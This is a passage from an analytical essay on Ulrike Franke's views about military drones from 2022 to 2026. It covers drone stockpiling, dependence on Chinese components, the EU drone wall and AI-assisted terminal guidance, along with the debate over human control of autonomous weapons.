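In 2023 Franke and Söderström urged Europeans to buy more expendable drones. In the later ECFR article, Franke wrote that if European countries had bought some 100,000 quadcopters that year, these would very likely "now be largely useless", though the idea had seemed sensible at the time. Lofthouse quotes her as saying that there is "no point in 'stocking' a drone force", since anything that existed in 2022 was obsolete.

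That last claim is too broad. The Shahed-136 existed in 2022, and Russia was still sending propeller-driven versions of it against Ukrainian cities almost every night in December 2025, according to *America's Drone Delusion*. The 100,000 quadcopters would have been useless only if Europeans had kept them. If they had given them to Ukraine, it would have used them up within a year at its 2023 rate of loss.

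Franke wants an industry that can raise production and change its designs quickly, rather than a large stock of drones. She recommends modular drones with interchangeable components, so that if the enemy learns to jam a radio, the manufacturer can replace it without redesigning the aircraft. This partly continues the 2023 paper, which had also recommended planning for a rapid increase in output. She wanted large numbers of cheap drones in both years, but by 2025 she wanted most of them to be built only once a war began.

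Factory capacity does not help much in the first weeks of a war. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to Euronews (2026), so 100,000 would last 11 days at that rate. Even Ukraine, fighting on its own territory with an army that wanted every drone it could get, took a year to double its output. A European army starting with a small production line would run out long before its factories could meet demand.

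A month's supply at Ukraine's rate would be 270,000 drones. If all were $350 FPV drones, they would cost about $95 million, roughly the price of two dozen Patriot interceptors. Many would be larger models, and European manufacturers would charge more, but Europe's bigger countries could afford to buy such a reserve and replace it regularly even at five times the price. Units could use up the older drones in training and fit new radios and software to the rest.

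Training takes a lot of drones. Franke said in Oxford that for every video of a successful strike there might be a dozen to fifty failures, and beginners presumably do worse. So her case against stockpiling is convincing when applied to a large one-off purchase that sits in a warehouse, but weak when applied to a modest reserve that an army constantly uses and replaces.

Manufacturers also need a reason to keep spare capacity in peacetime. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) favour binding defence contracts in exchange for Ukrainian drone expertise, which would give Ukrainian firms steady orders and NATO countries designs that have worked at the front. The European Commission has moved in this direction, at least in its 2026 action plan on drones, which emphasises industrial scaling and the rapid production of counter-drone technology (Euronews, 2026).

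### Chinese parts

Adaptable production still depends on a supply of parts such as motors. Chinese firms took over the civilian drone market soon after it emerged in the early 2010s because their low prices drove out Western competitors. By 2016, DJI made two-thirds of the world's consumer drones. China also makes most drone components, so a drone assembled in Ukraine may still contain Chinese motors, video transmitters and plastic parts.

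Franke sees several risks in depending on Chinese parts. Ukrainians had complained of defective Chinese components, which led to rumours of sabotage. China was already restricting exports of parts and materials during its trade dispute with the United States, which affected Ukraine. In a future war China might openly support the other side, and Franke told Forces News that it "could basically cut off production and delivery". Lofthouse also writes that DJI had altered its supply lines to deny Ukraine important capabilities, "no doubt" at the wish of the Chinese state, but it is unclear whether this last judgement is Franke's or his own.

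When Franke wrote, Ukraine had only recently begun to produce these parts itself, and she expected the shift to take a long time and to need European support. In 2026 both armies still imported most of the cable for their fibre-optic drones from China, often from the same suppliers. Ukraine suffered less from the price rise, mainly because it used fewer of these drones. Its Sting interceptors have 3D-printed bodies, which removes one foreign part, but their makers still buy commercial components for the rest.

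Europe starts from a worse position because, according to Franke, it "barely produces" civilian drones. Building factories for motors, magnets and circuit boards would take years, and their products would probably cost more than Chinese ones, so governments would have to pay the difference. Until those factories are running, a reserve of parts makes more sense than a reserve of finished drones, because a motor does not become obsolete when the enemy changes its jammers.

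### The drone wall

On the night of 9 September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Hours later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a "drone wall". The EU had rejected a Baltic proposal for one that spring. The wall would be a network of sensors, jammers and interceptors along the border with Russia and Belarus, not a physical barrier. Countries would use it to detect and track incoming drones together and stop them more cheaply than with fighter jets. The Commission wanted the whole system working by the end of 2027. *EU drone defense system operational in two years* (Shelton, 2025) reports that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, gave the same two-year timetable in October.

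The countries nearest Russia had good reasons to support the plan. Drones were repeatedly crossing their borders, the missiles that could stop them were scarce, and Estonian and Latvian start-ups were already developing parts of the system. But French President Emmanuel Macron said he was wary of the idea, and the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, argued that the wall would not be ready within three or four years. *Eastern Flank Watch and European Drone Wall* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, also describes disputes over cost and strategic focus.

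Franke objected mainly to the claims made for the wall. She told an event at the German Council on Foreign Relations in November 2025 that it had become "a silver bullet to all of our security questions". That autumn, people had reported drones over airports in Copenhagen, Berlin and elsewhere, and von der Leyen linked these sightings to the plan. But drones flown over Copenhagen airport have generally not been launched from Russia or Belarus, so sensors on the eastern border will miss them.

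She was more optimistic than Pistorius about the timetable, which she called "ambitious, but not impossible". She said armies already had many of the necessary radars and acoustic sensors or could easily modify them. She expected "a kind of drone wall operated by the national militaries", and stressed that the national systems would have to work together.

The plan has since been renamed the European Drone Defence Initiative and grown into a proposal for a "360-degree shield". In January 2026, the European Parliament called for a unified EU approach (European Commission, *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on drones*, 2026). In February, the Commission presented a separate plan focused on civilian internal security (European Commission, *New plan to counter drone threats*, 2026). This separation fairly closely resembles Franke's distinction between airports and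 the border, though she may not have influenced it. Joslyn (2026), in *EU ups drone cooperation amid hybrid threats*, still described Europe's drone security network as patchy.

According to DroneXL (2026), Franke judged by July 2026 that the EU had no drone wall and no plans for a continuous line of detection and interception from Finland to Romania. That makes her own view of the timetable look too hopeful. Individual countries could still connect their systems before the end of 2027, but 17 months is a short time to do that along a border of roughly 4,000 kilometres.

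The same month she told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Zunehmende Drohnensichtungen* (2026), that the growing number of drone sightings over critical infrastructure worried her, although many were private drones and some were birds or plastic bags. She described a case in Germany in which drones flew over a base where Ukrainian soldiers were learning to use an air defence system. She suspected that the drones came from Russia and were recording the soldiers' mobile phone numbers, so that Russia could locate the soldiers and their missiles at the front two months later. Even the cheapest drone can show an enemy whether a site's guards notice it and have the means to stop it.

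Franke said in the interview that "we" had never brought such a drone down, let alone found its pilot. She must have meant the drones flown over infrastructure, since NATO pilots had shot down drones over Poland the year before.

In August 2026 German police used a robot to defuse a drone loaded with explosives near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport, and thought a second drone might have collided with a DHL aircraft, according to Euractiv's *Merz* (2026). If someone launched them from inside Germany, which seems likely, a wall on the EU's eastern border would not have stopped them. Airports need their own sensors and jammers, and somebody on site with the legal power to use them. Germany had begun to address the legal problem in November 2025 through a law that lets the armed forces help local police intercept drones. Franke called the law "not the solution, but a step in the right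 direction".

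## AI and autonomous weapons in her commentary, 2022 to 2026

Software can handle a drone's take-off and landing, navigate without satellite signals, mark vehicles on the operator's screen or steer the drone over the last stretch of an attack, while a person still chooses the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, takes this definition from the US Department of Defense.

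A drone that flies a long way without a pilot is not necessarily autonomous in this sense. A Shahed can cover a thousand kilometres without one, but a person chose the coordinates. A quadcopter that searched a single field and picked out a truck by itself would be an autonomous weapon, even though it flew only a short distance.

Ukrainian sources often blur the distinction. According to CSIS, Ukraine has no legal or official definition of autonomy, and its military often calls uncrewed systems "autonomous" regardless of what they can do. The CSIS study sometimes uses the term loosely too, as when it describes a "fully autonomous strike" in which the pilot picks the target and the drone only carries out the final dive.

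### Why jamming leads to automation

Pilots of radio-controlled FPV drones tend to lose contact near the target, where they most need it. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger transmitters to disrupt wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal. CSIS reports that even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

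Terminal guidance gets round these problems by taking control before the link fails. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, works roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area and watches a reading of radio interference on the screen.
2. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through.
3. The pilot finds a target in the video, confirms it and locks on.
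4. The drone flies into the target by itself. The pilot can still correct its course slightly if the link survives.

Target recognition software has to lock on to a target before the drone comes within range of a jammer. It used to work from about 300 metres away, which left almost no margin. By 2025 the average distance in combat was a kilometre.

The software can be quite simple. According to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, basic systems only follow contrast in the camera image and need no training. More advanced ones use machine learning to tell types of object apart, so they can stay locked on a partly hidden target.

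The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module costs $50 to $100. Fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, but at 2026 prices a 50-kilometre spool costs at least 25 times as much. The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, which no guidance module can ensure. Both armies are therefore under financial pressure to choose the option with less human control.

### An arms race and "bloodless wars"

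Franke has warned that if one side has autonomous weapons, "the other side has to follow suit", and called this a great danger. ECFR's *Media mentions* quotes the remark without a date or an outlet. SPARTANAT's *How drones and autonomous weapons are changing warfare* (2022) attributes it to a documentary by the Swiss programme NZZ Format. SPARTANAT's notice is dated 11/05/2022, probably 5 November, since ECFR's list seems to come from that autumn. The film appears to be the one by Andrea Hauner described in *Krieg der Zukunft* (2023), a catalogue entry from the distributor Autentic.

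She held this view before the invasion. In March 2019, on the margins of an arms control conference in Berlin, she warned of a potential arms race in an interview with Liechtenstein (2019), *We are facing an increasing danger of a potential arms race*. In *Autonomous weapons, AI are future of defence but require ethical debate*, an undated interview from her time in ECFR's London office, she also told Brzozowski that parliament and the public still had many issues to discuss. Her current posts include one at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, according to RUSI's *Dr Ulrike Franke*.

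Her warning describes only part of what happened in Ukraine. Both armies jam drones, so each would want terminal guidance even if the other had none. The pressure she described is easier to see in the competition for speed. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's new AI centre, told AP in April 2026 that "we need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making". If one army cuts a minute from its decisions, the other has a reason to do the same, and shortening or skipping the human check on targets is an obvious way to save time.

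Franke also said that she did not believe in "bloodless wars" in which "the robots work it out among themselves". ECFR lists the remark under the subject of killer robots, again without a date. Nearby entries concern the Ukrainian counter-offensive and the drone attacks on Moscow, so she probably made it in 2023.

The evidence since then supports her. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People still steered the machines remotely. The attack spared Ukrainian infantry the risk, but the machines were fighting Russian soldiers, not other robots. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who said he had seen only drones on the battlefield and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered.

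In a third remark, Franke said that a person would continue to decide on the use of armed force, and that "the difference is physical distance". ECFR's *Media mentions* shows that she was commenting on a permit for San Francisco's police to kill with robots, apparently around the end of 2022, and not on the war in Ukraine. Police officers would operate those robots from a distance, as the law professor Ashley Deeks explained in UVA Today's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime*. Franke was describing how remote control works, and her remark is not evidence that she expected armies to keep a person in charge.

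### AI as an upgrade

In their 2023 paper, Franke and Söderström discuss AI under the heading of software-defined warfare, which means using software to improve weapons that armies already have and to handle battlefield data faster. They found that AI was making many existing systems a little better, for example by automating a drone's take-off and landing. They found no single new AI weapon comparable to the TB2 or the Shahed.

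AI was also speeding up targeting. Software picked out possible targets, a person confirmed them, and the information went automatically to Ukraine's battle management system. According to ECFR's paper, this cut the time between detecting and destroying a target to "just over 30 seconds".

Thirty seconds is hard to accept as typical, because an artillery shell fired from 20 kilometres away is in the air for about a minute. Kostiuk and colleagues report under five minutes for attacks coordinated over satellite links, which is much more plausible as a general figure. The 30 seconds may describe a best case at short range, or only the time until the gun crew received the target.

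Some of the paper's other evidence comes from people with a commercial interest. Alex Karp, chief executive of the American data company Palantir, said his firm was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Franke and Söderström attribute the claim to him but do not test it. They also list companies that used AI to translate intercepted Russian communications, analyse satellite images and sort social media posts.

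Some of these tools spread quickly. The 2023 paper says Ukraine's defence ministry used facial recognition from the American firm Clearview to identify dead Russian soldiers and notify their families. Kostiuk and colleagues report that more than 1,500 Ukrainian officials had received access, and that the software had helped to identify over 230,000 Russians on Ukrainian soil and link them to alleged war crimes. An error in linking someone to these crimes could put an innocent person under suspicion.

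Franke and Söderström found no clear evidence that Russia was using much advanced AI in military decision-making. Russian Telegram channels had reported in June 2023 that the Lancet could analyse images with AI, but the claim was hard to verify. The finding is now dated, since Kostiuk and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that Russia was building automatic guidance into drones such as the Lancet, although they still considered Ukraine the leader in AI-guided FPV drones.

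Franke was also right to expect that the war would speed up development. In a comment on military AI, probably from 2023, she called wars "incredible innovation drivers" and said that some things take 20 times as long in peacetime. Terminal guidance for FPV drones went from experiment to mass production in about two years.

### Hit rates with and without AI

The strongest argument for AI as an upgrade is the change in hit rates. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, each hit costs about $2,300 with plain $350 drones and $600 when each drone has a $100 module.

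Several things make the real gain smaller or less certain:

- The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and the manufacturers want to sell the modules.
- Very good pilots already hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so the module would only about double their success.
- A hit means that the drone struck within a "reasonable radius". It may reach a tank without striking the thin armour that it needs to penetrate.

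According to the study, strikes also become three to four times more likely to succeed, although its own ranges imply 3.5 to eight times. Even at the lowest of these estimates, a $100 module would easily pay for itself. Beginners benefit most, since they can learn the automatic functions in half an hour to a day.

AI guidance was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. AI therefore cannot explain much of what drones achieved in the war's first three years.

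### Swarms

In her Oxford lecture in November 2024, Franke played down swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. Lofthouse reports that she thought they looked good on social media but had not yet worked in any military application. His article also calls autonomous drones "the theme of 2025", but does not attribute that phrase to her.

CSIS agreed with her a few months later, finding only small experiments and no swarm whose drones communicated, made decisions and adapted together. Swarming had advanced a little by February 2026, when Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to fly three to eight drones at once, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. A person sets the objective, and the software divides up the routes, roles and timing. Swarmer trained the software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, a figure that measures how much data the company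 had and not how well the drones fight.

Small coordinated groups of drones are in use, so Franke's claim that swarms had not worked anywhere is now slightly out of date. Large autonomous swarms were still experimental in early 2026, and developers were testing tools for them that April.

Jamming helps explain the slow progress. Terminal guidance makes a single drone less dependent on radio, but drones in a swarm have to communicate with each other, and an enemy can jam those links too. A group of eight drones needs far fewer messages than one of several hundred. Frontline soldiers told Kostiuk and colleagues that they were cautious about scaling up.

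### Does a person still decide?

CSIS in 2025 and Kostiuk and colleagues in 2026 both found that people still decided whether to attack. On this evidence, Ukrainian forces did not normally carry out strikes without human approval in early 2026. Russian practice is harder to establish, and outsiders can rarely tell from a video or a wreck whether a pilot confirmed the target.

The technology is close, however. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance kit called ZIR that, with open-source autopilot software, can find and destroy targets in a set zone without communication. If it works as described and nobody confirms the individual targets, it meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The Fourth Law also plans to move beyond terminal guidance to automatic bombing, automatic target recognition, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing.

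Tsvok told AP that AI could automate "parts of the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. He expected a network of coordinated smart weapons within three to five years, but said the goal was not "reaching 100% autonomy". These remarks leave open which steps a person would still control.

Approving an attack is also different from controlling it. An FPV drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. If the link fails after the pilot locks on, nobody can call the drone off if a soldier raises his hands or a civilian car pulls up. CSIS writes that operators can override automatic functions, but they need a working link to do so, and armies buy terminal guidance because they expect to lose that link.

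### The dispute over human control

Ukraine's argument for more autonomy starts from its shortage of soldiers. According to CSIS, its military's central aim is to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines. Software does not get tired or frightened, and it can recognise some decoys that fool people. Tsvok called AI a matter of "our survival". For a country fighting a larger invader, this is a serious moral argument as well as a military one, because people also die when these weapons are delayed.

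Misidentification is the most immediate objection. The software in the ZIR kit can recognise infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, but recognising a minivan does not establish whether soldiers or a family are inside. Ukrainian developers also train small models on small datasets, which they have to update whenever the enemy changes its camouflage. Tired pilots with a blurred picture make mistakes too. Hit rates do not show whether software or pilots are worse at identifying targets, because a strike on the wrong van still counts as a hit.

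Critics also ask who would be responsible for such a mistake. Kostiuk and colleagues argue that a human operator must remain accountable because no legal framework covers a machine's responsibility. Yet a person can approve targets without properly checking them. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*, describe critics' objections to the targeting systems Lavender and Gospel, where human oversight often shrank to a "rubber stamp" lasting seconds. Neither system is Ukrainian, but if Ukraine really destroyed targets within 30 seconds of detecting them, whoever confirmed those targets also had very little time.

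Frank Sauer, writing for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, worries more about escalation. If combat becomes too fast for people to follow, machines might set off a "flash war" before anyone can intervene. He wants limits on autonomy that vary with the context. *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (De Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) similarly warns that people could quickly lose control of whole areas of military operations.

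Marxsen's *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026) explains that states have failed to agree on an international ban on fully autonomous weapons or a convention on AI in weapons. They have mostly debated what human control should mean, and the term is still vague. Meanwhile, the Bundeswehr plans to use weapons with autonomous capabilities. Blätter's *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026) complains that hardly anyone discusses the ethical and legal questions, years after Franke asked for that discussion.

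Franke's remarks express concern about an arms race, but they do not call for a ban. Her warning can even be used to argue for developing autonomous weapons, because if an army has to follow an enemy that fields them, a government that gives them up alone puts its own soldiers at risk. The warning is a better argument for limits that bind both sides, though these would be very hard to agree on or verify while Russia and Ukraine are at war.

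Limits that depend on the target might be more realistic. The Fourth Law has proposed sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, detect an incoming FPV drone and take off by themselves to destroy it. A person could hardly approve each launch in time, and the target would be a machine. An army could allow these automatic launches and still require a pilot to confirm every attack on people, although both uses would share the same cameras and much of the same software.
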